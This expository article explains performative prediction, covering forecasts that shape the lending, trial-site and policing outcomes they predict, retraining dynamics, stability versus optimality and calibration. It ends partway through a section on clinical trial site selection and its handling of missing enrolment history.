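# Self-fulfilling predictions when forecasting models steer regulated resource allocation

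## How a forecast used to allocate resources changes what it forecasts

A forecasting model is a program that uses facts about a case, such as an applicant's income and debts, to estimate the chance of some outcome, such as default on a loan. Organisations use these forecasts to decide who gets something scarce. Drug companies use them to pick hospitals for clinical trials, lenders use them to decide who gets credit and at what price, and police departments use them to choose where officers patrol.

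In all of these cases the forecast affects what it forecasts. A hospital that the drug company passes over will enrol no patients in the trial, however many it could have found. A prediction that changes the outcome or data it is about is called a performative prediction. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" does the thing it describes. Predictions in astronomy are not performative. For example, the sociologist Merton (1948) observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

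### Once round the loop

A lender, for example, starts with a file of past borrowers that lists each one's features (income, debts, credit score) and outcome (repaid or defaulted). An analyst fits a model to the file by having a computer search for the formula that best reproduces the recorded outcomes. When a new applicant arrives, the model turns the applicant's features into a score, such as a 16% chance of default, and an allocation rule turns the score into a decision. The rule may approve everyone below 20% and refuse the rest, or it may set the interest rate, charging 8% for scores under 10% and 15% for scores between 10% and 20%. Some months later, the borrower repays or defaults. The lender adds the case to its file, and the analyst fits the next model to the longer file.

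Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, drew this sequence as a block diagram and found five places where a decision can feed back into it. They checked the list against 24 papers on automated decisions. A decision can change who is considered next time, as when a group that a college often rejects stops applying. It can change the people themselves, as when readers' opinions drift with the news a site recommends, or only the features used to represent them, as when repaying a loan raises a credit score. It can also change the outcome being predicted, or which cases are recorded in the data. These last two effects matter most for allocation because they determine whether a forecast appears to have come true.

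### Three ways a forecast can appear to come true

A decision based on a forecast can change the outcome being forecast. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of default at 8% interest and a 16% chance at 15% interest, because the higher payments take more of each month's pay. The model predicts 16%, the lender charges 15%, and sixteen of every hundred such borrowers default. The forecast is correct, but at 8% interest only ten would have defaulted and it would have been too high. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses this mechanism as an illustration, as do Pagan and colleagues. How large the effect is in real lending is an empirical question, discussed in the section on credit.

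In other cases the decision determines whether anyone records an outcome at all. Suppose a drug company's model predicts that a hospital would enrol two patients, below the company's cutoff of five, so the company passes it over. Even if the hospital would have enrolled twelve, the company's records will contain nothing that contradicts the forecast. If an analyst enters the missing outcome as a zero, the records will seem to confirm it. Data with outcomes only for the cases that past decisions selected have *selective labels* (a "label" is a recorded outcome). This problem is hard to solve by analysing the same data more cleverly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a lender can easily see the features of new applicants but not whether their risk of default has changed, and that a lender with an automatic way to find out would not need the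 model.

Selective labels can make a model's forecasts wrong even when those forecasts change nobody's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a toy example, restated here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a trait coded −1, and the rest have it coded +1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between zero and a ceiling. An applicant's score is θ times the trait, and the lender accepts any score of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best-fitting θ would be zero and everyone would get a loan. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only the +1 applicants and sees all of them repay, so the next fit pushes θ up to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 4, the model then gives the rejected applicants a 1.8% chance of repaying, when the true figure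 is 100%. The lender can never correct this error from its own records, because it never lends to those applicants and so never sees them repay. The model is too rigid to predict that everyone repays, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

Finally, the decision may determine what share of offences is recorded. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. In one, a light patrol records 10 of them. A forecast of high crime sends extra officers to the other, and they record 30. If the extra officers also deter some crime, so that offences there fall to 80, and they still record 30% of them, the records show 24 offences. That is more than twice the figure for the first district, so the records appear to support the forecast even though crime fell.

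Pagan and colleagues group policing with hiring and lending, where outcomes exist only for the people selected. That fits a district with no patrols, but most districts have some, so their records of offences are partial, whereas a hospital the drug company never uses has no record. The remedies therefore differ. The drug company has to try some hospitals it would otherwise skip, while the police need a count of offences that does not depend on where officers go.

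### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, or makes the records look as if the outcome occurred. A self-negating prediction makes the outcome less likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give an example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and congest it.

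Whether a prediction should fulfil or defeat itself depends on the outcome. A prediction of high risk should usually defeat itself, because people make it in order to prevent the harm. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls the influence of predictions on outcomes "a feature, not a bug", because people forecast disease in order to cure it. A prediction of success may reasonably fulfil itself. If a drug company expects a hospital to recruit well, sends it a trained research nurse and gets good recruitment, only a rival hospital that would have done as well with the same nurse might have cause to complain.

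Fybish and Susnjak compare two medical models. One predicts which patients will be back in hospital soon after discharge, and a high score triggers follow-up care. If 100 patients each have a 40% chance of returning and follow-up cuts this to 15%, about 15 return instead of 40, so the forecast turns out wrong because the follow-up worked. The other model predicts death. A high score can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Withdrawal may well be right for a patient who is beyond help, but the death doesn't show whether the patient was beyond help.

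The same forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely, depending on the allocation rule. If a lender responds to a forecast of default by raising the interest rate, the borrower becomes more likely to default, whereas offering a smaller loan or a longer term makes default less likely. An allocation rule is dangerous when it withholds a resource from exactly the cases where that resource would have prevented the predicted harm.

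In the hospital's records, the readmission model appears to have overestimated the readmission rate by 25 percentage points. An analyst who fits a new model to those records will find that such patients seldom return, and the hospital may then drop the follow-up that was keeping them at home.

### What it means for a forecast to be accurate

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 200 applicants a 20% chance of default, about 40 of them should default. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases, usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two defaulters scored 0.9 and 0.4 and two repayers 0.6 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Squared error penalises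 each forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, so a 20% forecast of default gets a penalty of 0.64 if the borrower defaults (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.04 if they repay (0.2 × 0.2).

A model can be well calibrated and still score poorly on other measures. If half of all borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a 50% chance of default is perfectly calibrated, but it has an AUC of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25, and is useless for telling one borrower from another.

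All three measures compare the forecast with what happened. An allocator also needs to know the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same case under a different decision. The borrower described earlier has a 10% chance of default at 8% interest and a 16% chance at 15% interest, but the lender only sees the result of the rate it charged. A counterfactual prediction gives both probabilities. The choice of rate depends on the difference of six percentage points between them, which the lender can't find by comparing the 16% forecast with the defaults that followed.

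### Can a public forecast be right?

Long before machine learning, economists and sociologists asked whether a public forecast of human affairs could be correct. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought it could not. His 1928 book attacked business forecasters, arguing that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", as Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*. He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty, with each man trying to guess the other's guess.

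Morgenstern worried about forecasts that defeat themselves, while Merton worried about those that fulfil themselves and named them self-fulfilling prophecies. In Merton's parable, a sound bank fails in 1932 because a rumour of its insolvency sends every depositor to withdraw at once. His main application, to race in America, was a case of allocation. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of most other jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to take work at struck plants, and the unionists pointed to this as proof. As evidence that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. He called the result a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof. Merton's definition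 requires the belief to be false at the start, but present usage does not. In a footnote, he calls a prophecy that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy".

In 1954 two papers proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *p*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*. If *R* is continuous, with no jumps, at least one correct forecast must exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing: a line from the left side of a square to the right, drawn without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal, where *R*(*p*) = *p*. For example, suppose that some voters rally to the underdog, so that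 a candidate's share is 70% minus a quarter of the published forecast. A forecast of 60% would produce a share of 55%, but a forecast of 56% would be correct.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but gives little help in finding it. The forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement, and *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) concludes that forecasters may never learn the right number. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

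Allocation by cutoff violates the continuity assumption. In the earlier example, patients return 40% of the time without follow-up and 15% of the time with it. If the hospital offers follow-up to anyone with a forecast of 30% or more, any forecast at or above the cutoff leads to a 15% return rate and any forecast below it leads to a 40% rate, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo proved that a predictor that picks its forecasts partly at random can still match outcomes on average, however outcomes respond to forecasts, and that an algorithm can find such a predictor efficiently. In this example, the predictor would give two patients in five a forecast of 30% and the other three a forecast just below it, and 30% would return overall. This agreement is rather limited, since no individual patient has a 30% chance of returning.

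More than one forecast can also be correct. If the probability of an outcome always equals the published forecast, every forecast is calibrated. Publishing 50% gives an expected squared error of 0.25, while publishing 10% or 90% gives 0.09. Perdomo shows more generally that a predictor can match the probabilities it brings about for every type of case and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. A lower error also doesn't show which outcome is better for people. If the outcome is loan default, forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same error, but borrowers would prefer 10%. The next section describes the framework that researchers have built since 2020, which starts from this difference between a forecast confirmed by the data it helps produce and the best forecast available.

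### What regulation adds

A video site that acts on its forecasts answers mainly to its owners and to its users, who can leave if they get bored. Organizations that allocate trial places, credit or police patrols must follow public rules about how they choose. Drug regulators and research ethics committees oversee the company running a trial, credit and discrimination law binds the lender, and the police answer to courts and elected officials. These organizations also have obligations to patients who might benefit from a trial close to home, borrowers entitled to fair treatment, and residents who need protection but also have to live with the patrols. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that performative prediction places new responsibilities on those who build and use predictive systems and on regulators and policy-makers.

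An allocator is responsible for how it makes its forecasts accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between reducing error by learning existing patterns and reducing it by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A lender that charges uncertain borrowers such high rates that they almost certainly default improves its accuracy by steering, and treats its customers worse in the process.

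Regulators also depend on records that the forecasts have already affected. If a bank examiner asks for proof that a model predicts default, the lender will provide records of loans on which it has already charged higher rates to borrowers the model rated as risky.

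## What happens when a model is retrained on the effects of its own predictions

When forecasts change outcomes, a lender's new records differ from the ones its model was trained on. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the model on the latest records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed the effects of this repeated retraining in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field.

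Suppose a lender's borrowers are all alike, so they all get the same forecast *p* of default. A higher forecast leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the true probability of default is *a* + 0.5*p*. Here *a* is the probability of default when the forecast is zero, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true probability by five points. The value 0.5 was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and does not come from lending data.

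### Stable and optimal predictors

The distribution map, written *D*(*f*), gives the data that result when predictor *f* is in use. For this lender, *D*(*p*) is a set of loans of which a fraction *a* + 0.5*p* defaulted. The map does not describe how the predictor changes the data. Its output depends only on the predictor currently in use, so using the same predictor again always produces the same data.

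An analyst can score any predictor against any file, including a file that a different predictor helped to produce. Write Risk(*g*, *D*(*f*)) for the average error of predictor *g* on the data that *f* produces. The performative risk of *f* is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*f*) = Risk(*f*, *D*(*f*))

A predictor *f* is performatively stable if no alternative beats it on the data it produces, so Risk(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ Risk(*g*, *D*(*f*)) for every *g*. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so Risk(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ Risk(*g*, *D*(*g*)) for every *g*. An analyst can test for stability by scoring the alternatives on the present data, but testing for optimality requires scoring each alternative on the data it would have produced.

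With *a* = 0.1 and squared error, three possible forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast in use | Share who default | Error of a 0% forecast | Error of a 10% forecast | Error of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.150 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.160 |

The performative risks on the diagonal are 0.100, 0.130 and 0.160. The 20% forecast is stable because no forecast scores better than 0.160 on the data that the 20% forecast produces. The 0% forecast is optimal because it has the lowest performative risk, 0.100.

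A lender using the 20% forecast can confirm that the forecast is stable by refitting the model on its own records and getting the same answer. It cannot discover from those records that 0% would be better, because the 0% forecast has an error of 0.200 on them. That error would fall to 0.100 only after the lender adopted the 0% forecast and cut its interest rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

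Their distinction between learning and steering corresponds to two parts of performative risk. If *f* is the predictor now in use and *g* a possible replacement, then

PR(*g*) = Risk(*g*, *D*(*f*)) + [Risk(*g*, *D*(*g*)) − Risk(*g*, *D*(*f*))]

The first term measures how well *g* fits present conditions, and the bracket measures how much that fit improves or worsens when using *g* changes those conditions. For a switch from 20% to 0%, the sum is 0.200 + (0.100 − 0.200). The 0% forecast fits the present data worse than the 20% forecast, and scores better overall only because using it lowers the number of defaults.

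### Why retraining can settle

Suppose the lender's oldest loans date from before it used forecasts to set rates, and 10% of them ended in default. The first model forecasts 0.10. Once the lender charges for that risk, 15% default, so the second model forecasts 0.15. That leads to 17.5% defaults and a third forecast of 0.175. The forecasts keep rising towards 0.20, where they match the outcomes but the default rate is twice what it was originally. At each step, the analyst followed standard practice by correcting a model that had underestimated defaults.

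Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way when the data respond weakly enough to the predictor. Their condition involves three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond. If two predictors differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure of difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one heap of data into the other. For the lender ε is 0.5, since ten more points on the forecast turn five loans in a hundred from repaid to defaulted.
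- Curvature, γ, is the least amount by which the slope of the error changes as the predictor moves one unit. Mathematicians call an error with γ above zero strongly convex.
- Smoothness, β, is the most by which that slope changes when a data point (or the predictor) moves one unit. The slope of squared error is 2(*p* − *y*), where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, so both γ and β are 2.

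If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable predictor from any starting point. After *k* rounds, the distance to that predictor is at most (εβ/γ)^*k* times the starting distance. For the lender, εβ/γ is 0.5, and the distance to 0.20 halves each round, from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.025.

The condition works because it makes each retraining bring any two predictors closer together. If two predictors are a distance *d* apart, the datasets they produce differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the two error curves differ by at most βε*d* at any point. Each curve's slope changes by at least γ per unit of movement, so the curves' lowest points, which are the retrained predictors, are at most βε*d*/γ apart. When εβ/γ is below one, this distance is smaller than *d*, and repeated retraining converges to one stable predictor from any starting point.

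Convergence can still take a long time. The lender needs seven retrainings to bring its forecast within a tenth of a percentage point of 20%. If it has to wait two years before each retraining to learn which loans default, that takes fourteen years.

### Why retraining can fail to settle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that retraining may never converge if any one of their conditions fails. Suppose a hospital helps patients in proportion to their forecast risk *p*, so that their true risk is 0.9 − *p*. If the model forecasts 20%, patients get little help and 70% of them have the bad outcome. The next model forecasts 70%, so patients get a lot of help and only 20% do. The model after that forecasts 20% again. Here ε is 1, equal to γ/β, and the forecasts alternate forever, although a forecast of 45% would be stable.

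Older data can help in such a case. In the pooled records from both rounds, 45% of patients had the bad outcome, so a model trained on them reaches the stable forecast immediately. Khorsandi, Gupta, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a wider class of problems than using the latest data alone, and that it can converge faster than is possible with the latest data alone.

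Cutoffs cause a more persistent problem. The hospital described earlier gives follow-up care to patients with a forecast of 30% or more, and that care cuts their return rate from 40% to 15%. The first model forecasts 40%, so patients get follow-up and 15% return. The second model forecasts 15%, so the hospital drops the follow-up and 40% return. As retraining continues, the hospital alternately restores and withdraws the same care. Perdomo points out that school counselors often use this kind of cutoff to choose which students get extra attention, and that the 2020 theorem does not cover such cutoffs. In a varied population, the change is less abrupt because a small change in the model moves only some people across the cutoff, and the size of the effect depends on how many people are close to it.

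The curvature condition matters even when outcomes hardly respond to predictions. If the error is a linear function of the predictor's parameter, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other. In the 2020 counterexample, the parameter flips between 1 and −1 for every ε above zero. Analysts can restore curvature by penalising large parameters, a common practice known as regularisation.

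A neural network's error is usually not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore makes the distribution map depend on the network's predictions instead. Two networks that give everyone the same forecasts then produce the same data, even if their parameters differ. The error has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, a condition that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes as much easier to satisfy.

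The theorem also assumes that the analyst sees all the data each predictor produces. For an analyst who sees only a sample in each round, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved only that retraining ends up near the stable point, and their proof requires ε to be below half of γ/β. The number of cases the proof requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features.

### The forecast with the lowest error

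A lender might give up on stability and look for the forecast with the lowest performative risk. If a fraction *q* of borrowers default, a forecast *p* has an expected squared error of *q* − 2*qp* + *p*². Putting *a* + 0.5*p* in place of *q* makes the *p*² terms cancel, which leaves

PR(*p*) = *a* + (0.5 − 2*a*)*p*

The error is linear in *p*, so the best forecast is at one end of the scale. With *a* = 0.1, the error is 0.1 + 0.3*p*, so the best forecast is 0%. Default stays at 10%, half the rate that retraining leads to. With *a* = 0.4, the error is 0.4 − 0.3*p*, so the best forecast is 100%, which raises default from 40% to 90%. Retraining would have stopped at 80%, with an error of 0.16. The error at 100% is only 0.10 because borrowers who nearly all default are easy to predict.

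The borrowers with *a* = 0.1 benefited by luck, since the direction of the push depends only on whether *a* is below or above 0.25. A lender could choose a loss function that rewards repayment, as discussed in the section on choosing what the predictor should serve. The lender would also have to be dishonest to issue the lowest-error forecasts, announcing 0% while expecting 10%, or 100% while expecting 90%.

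When forecasts have a weaker effect, the best forecast need not be at an extreme, but it is still exaggerated. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each further point on the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast, about 63%, is correct. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 70%, although the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the error because it moves the chance of heads further from 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. If each point on the forecast adds half a point or more, the best forecast is 0% or 100%, unless all forecasts have the same expected error.

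A theorem in the 2020 paper shows that the distance between the stable and optimal predictors is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the error on a case can change per unit of change in its outcome. For the lender, *L* is 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the two forecasts are within 50 percentage points of each other. They can be almost that far apart. When *a* = 0.249, the stable forecast is 49.8% and the optimal one is 0%.

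Finding the optimum takes more than retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses an upper limit on the sensitivity to decide which predictors are worth trying. Suppose the lender with *a* = 0.1 now forecasts 20% and knows that ε is at most 0.5. On its present records, a 0% forecast has an error of 0.20. The change in the data caused by moving the forecast 20 points can alter that error by at most 0.10, so the error in use would be between 0.10 and 0.30. That might beat the present 0.16, so 0% is worth a trial. By the same reasoning, a 100% forecast would have an error of at least 0.40, so the lender can rule it out without charging anyone the corresponding interest rate. The method still requires trials with real borrowers, and it looks for the lowest error even if that means more defaults.

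### Calibrated forecasts always exist, and can be useless

The 2020 theorem assumes that outcomes respond smoothly and weakly to predictions. Perdomo's 2025 proof drops both assumptions and shows that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts if it may choose them partly at random. The proof covers only how a forecast about a person affects that person's outcome. It does not cover people who change their features in response to the model, such as an applicant who closes a credit card to look safer.

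The proof reduces the problem to online calibration, which seems harder. In online calibration, a forecaster repeatedly faces an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome and may try to make the forecaster miscalibrated. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a forecaster can still stay calibrated in the long run. A population also reacts after seeing forecasts, but it isn't trying to make the forecaster miscalibrated, so any method that stays calibrated against the opponent will also stay calibrated with the population.

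One such method, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005, tallies past errors, giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present one. It raises its forecast if similar forecasts were too low on balance and lowers it if they were too high. It settles on the forecast at which the past errors cancel out, or on 0% or 100% if they never do. When they cancel out, the next error has no existing bias to add to, so the accumulated error grows only with the square root of the number of cases. To turn this into a finished predictor, the analyst keeps the forecasting rule from every round and picks one at random for each new case.

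The finished predictor can satisfy many calibration tests at once, such as whether forecasts match outcomes among applicants under 25 or among those with two previous loans. With 100 such tests and a million cases, Perdomo's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average error weighted by each test is at most about 0.021. Because that average is taken over the whole population, forecasts for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants could still be off by 21 percentage points on average. Halving that limit takes four times as many cases.

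Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor passing suitable tests of this kind is also performatively stable under squared error. Calibration algorithms therefore lead to stability rather than optimality. The lender with *a* = 0.1 would end up at 20% again.

They can also lead to a much worse predictor, the kind mentioned earlier that matches outcomes but explains none of their variation. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an outcome is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts, so no single forecast is exactly right. A predictor that picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, and it passes, to any desired precision, every test that does not change abruptly between those two forecasts. Its squared error of 0.25 is nearly the worst possible in this example. A constant forecast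 of 0% would make the outcome happen 1% of the time, for a squared error of 0.01.

An examiner who saw only the calibrated predictor's records would find no fault with it, because the outcomes look as if they were drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. Perdomo notes that an observer might take it for a great predictor that has no influence on the data.

### From a trial run to the whole population

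Organisations often try a model in a few branches or job centres before using it everywhere. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far to trust such a trial when its participants react to the predictions and the wider population may react differently.

Suppose the lender with *a* = 0.1 tries its model in one city, where the default rate rises by half a point for every point added to the forecast. After enough retraining, the model forecasts 20%, and 20% of the city's borrowers default. The lender then adopts the model nationally. If borrowers elsewhere react the opposite way, perhaps because branches there respond to a high forecast with smaller loans, their risk is 0.1 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 20% then produces no defaults, an error of 20 points. The first model's forecast of 10% would have produced a default rate of 5%, an error of only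 five points. Rodemann and colleagues find that the worst case has this general form, in which predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample and self-negating in the population.

Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than the best model available. Part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, as in ordinary statistics. Another part depends on *m*/*n*, the share of the sample whose data changed after the predictions, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it if that share stays the same. This part also grows with each retraining on the reacting sample, exponentially if the data are sensitive enough. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A job centre that uses its predictions to help more people has weaker guarantees about how well its model will work on new clients.

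They advise applying the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, to the wider population. The later samples are still useful for estimating what share of the population will react, and more rounds can make that estimate more precise. This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, which assumes that the lender retrains on the same population it makes forecasts for.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the size of these limits with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. If a model that predicts who will stay unemployed is retrained on the changed data, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that its error on the population exceeds its error on the sample by no more than 0.3. Almost all of that, 0.29, comes from the 3% whose data changed. The error is measured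 as logistic loss, and a forecast of 50% for everyone would score 0.69, so even a small response makes the guarantee loose. Historical records of predictions are usually unavailable, so the calculation assumes that the changes were responses to a model.

In a second exercise, they simulated training the job seekers with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50%, and assumed that everyone trained found work. The upper limit on the model's error rose with the share trained. That limit is the largest error the theory allows, so the actual error might rise much less, or not at all. The simulation therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that predictions become less reliable as more people get training.

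### Assumptions that rarely hold in practice

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the 2026 survey, questions how well the framework fits real institutions. The standard version treats the data as depending on the model's exact parameters, as if borrowers could see them. But lenders normally keep their models private, and borrowers react to an offer or a refusal. Researchers have developed versions in which only the predictions matter, but the survey finds no conclusive solution for cases where people have only a rough idea of how a model works.

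The theory also assumes that people have finished reacting to the model before the analyst collects new data. Drivers may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, but loan applicants can take years to learn what a lender rewards. A lender that retrains sooner learns from a population that is still changing. Brown and colleagues extended the theory in 2022 to cases where the data depend on earlier data as well as on the model, and proved that retraining still converges under similar conditions. When several lenders share the same customers, each lender's data depend on every lender's model, and Piliouras and Yu found that retraining can then become chaotic.

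Repeated retraining uses a lot of data, and according to the survey it is practical only where samples are easy to obtain, which in effect means in a simulation. A lender that could accurately simulate its borrowers' reactions would not need to retrain on real ones. The survey also notes that stable and optimal predictors can be far apart even for simple distribution maps, in which case retraining leads to a stable predictor that is far from optimal.

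Nobody has yet measured a full distribution map in the real world. Doing so would require an institution to deploy many different models and record what followed each time, which would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. According to the survey, no such dataset is known. Most experiments instead add simulated reactions to real data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for example, took a public credit-scoring dataset and assumed that applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default, without becoming any more or less likely to repay. The theorems are sound, but it is an open question whether a particular lender or police force meets their conditions.

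The theorems on retraining also assume that the new data include an outcome for every case, but a drug company's records lack outcomes for the hospitals it passes over.

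## Trial site selection: when sites that are passed over leave no record

A company that tests a drug, called the sponsor, recruits patients through hospitals and clinics called sites. At each site a doctor, called the investigator, enrols patients who meet the trial's entry criteria. Slow sites delay the trial or leave it with too few patients for a clear result, so sponsors try to forecast how many patients each site would enrol. They learn the true number only for the sites they use.

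### How sponsors choose sites

Existing relationships with doctors or facilities have often swayed the choice of trial sites, according to Cyprus Mail's *Big pharma bets on AI to speed up clinical trials* (2023). *Enhancing site selection strategies in clinical trial recruitment using real-world data modeling* (Hulstaert, Twick and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic search. The sponsor looks through databases of past trials for sites that enrolled well in the same disease, sometimes adds data on where patients live, and draws up a shortlist. It then uses a feasibility questionnaire to ask those sites how many patients they expect to enrol.

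Insurance claims are a newer source. Each claim records a diagnosis, drug or procedure that a provider billed for, so claims show roughly how many patients with a disease a hospital treats, even if the hospital has never run a trial. A forecasting model uses claims and past enrolment to rank sites. The sponsor works down the list until it has enough sites, so the allocation rule consists of the ranking and the stopping point.

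Past enrolment usually counts heavily in site selection. *Quantifying and visualizing site performance in clinical trials* (Yang, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2018) calls a site's record the strongest predictor of its future performance. It also reports that the same investigator's results could vary greatly from one trial to the next, so a record of one or two trials may be mostly luck.

### A model that codes missing history as zero

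Hulstaert and colleagues at the drug company Janssen tried to forecast, before a trial began, how many patients each American site would enrol. They built separate models for inflammatory bowel disease and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Enrolment records came from a database to which sponsors contribute voluntarily, and insurance claims came from a firm with data on more than 300 million patients. Other inputs included the number of specialists at the site, its publications, its ongoing trials and its earlier trials for Janssen.

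Their simplest model was a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts:

expected patients = months open × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a feature of the site, such as its past monthly enrolment, and the weights *b* are those that best fit the data. The researchers also fitted more flexible models built from many decision trees, including XGBoost. They trained the models on 80% of the sites and tested them on the rest against two baselines. One forecast the same median number for every site, and the other forecast the median of each site's own past enrolment.

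The table gives the rank correlation (1 means the forecasts put the sites in the right order, and 0 means their order is no better than chance) and the average error in patients per site.

| Method | Rank correlation, bowel disease | Rank correlation, myeloma | Average error, bowel disease | Average error, myeloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same median for every site | – | – | 1.76 | 2.31 |
| Site's own past median | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
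| Poisson regression | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 2.52 |
| XGBoost | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

XGBoost ranked sites much better than their past medians did. In picking out the top 30% of sites, its AUC was 0.78 in bowel disease and 0.74 in myeloma, against 0.51 and 0.57 for the past medians. It was only modestly accurate at forecasting actual numbers, explaining 22% of the variation in bowel disease and 13% in myeloma. In myeloma, guessing the same number for every site gave a smaller average error. The test may also overstate the models' accuracy, because "months open" runs until the site enrols its last patient, a date nobody knows when choosing sites.

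Hulstaert and colleagues set missing features to zero. A site with no trials in the past five years therefore gets the same past enrolment value as a site that ran trials and enrolled nobody. So does a site whose trials were all for sponsors that don't share their data.

For a newcomer, the model forecasts the average that sites with a zero went on to enrol, which need not be zero. Suppose the training data contain 100 such sites, of which sixty are newcomers that go on to enrol eight patients each and forty are proven failures that go on to enrol two each. If no other feature separates them, the model forecasts 5.6 patients for every site, which is 2.4 too few for the newcomers. Hulstaert and colleagues created a yes-or-no feature for past trial experience, which might separate the two groups, but they dropped any feature that contributed little to the forecasts. Some sponsor also chose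 to try each of the sixty newcomers, so the data are of little help in forecasting enrolment at sites that nobody has tried.

The gap can also be filled with an average. In their own baseline, Hulstaert and colleagues gave a site without a record the median enrolment of the other sites. *A Machine Learning Approach for Recruitment Prediction in Clinical Trial Design* (Liu, Allen and colleagues, 2021) used a baseline that gave a site with no history in a disease the average for that disease in the site's country, then for the disease anywhere, then for broader groups of diseases. An average is also a guess, but it treats an unknown site as typical, while a zero groups it with the worst performers.

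Some of the Janssen features give an advantage to previously selected sites even when no data are missing. A site has few ongoing trials partly because sponsors have not chosen it, and the model may then rank it lower for having few trials.

### A model trained on invented zeros

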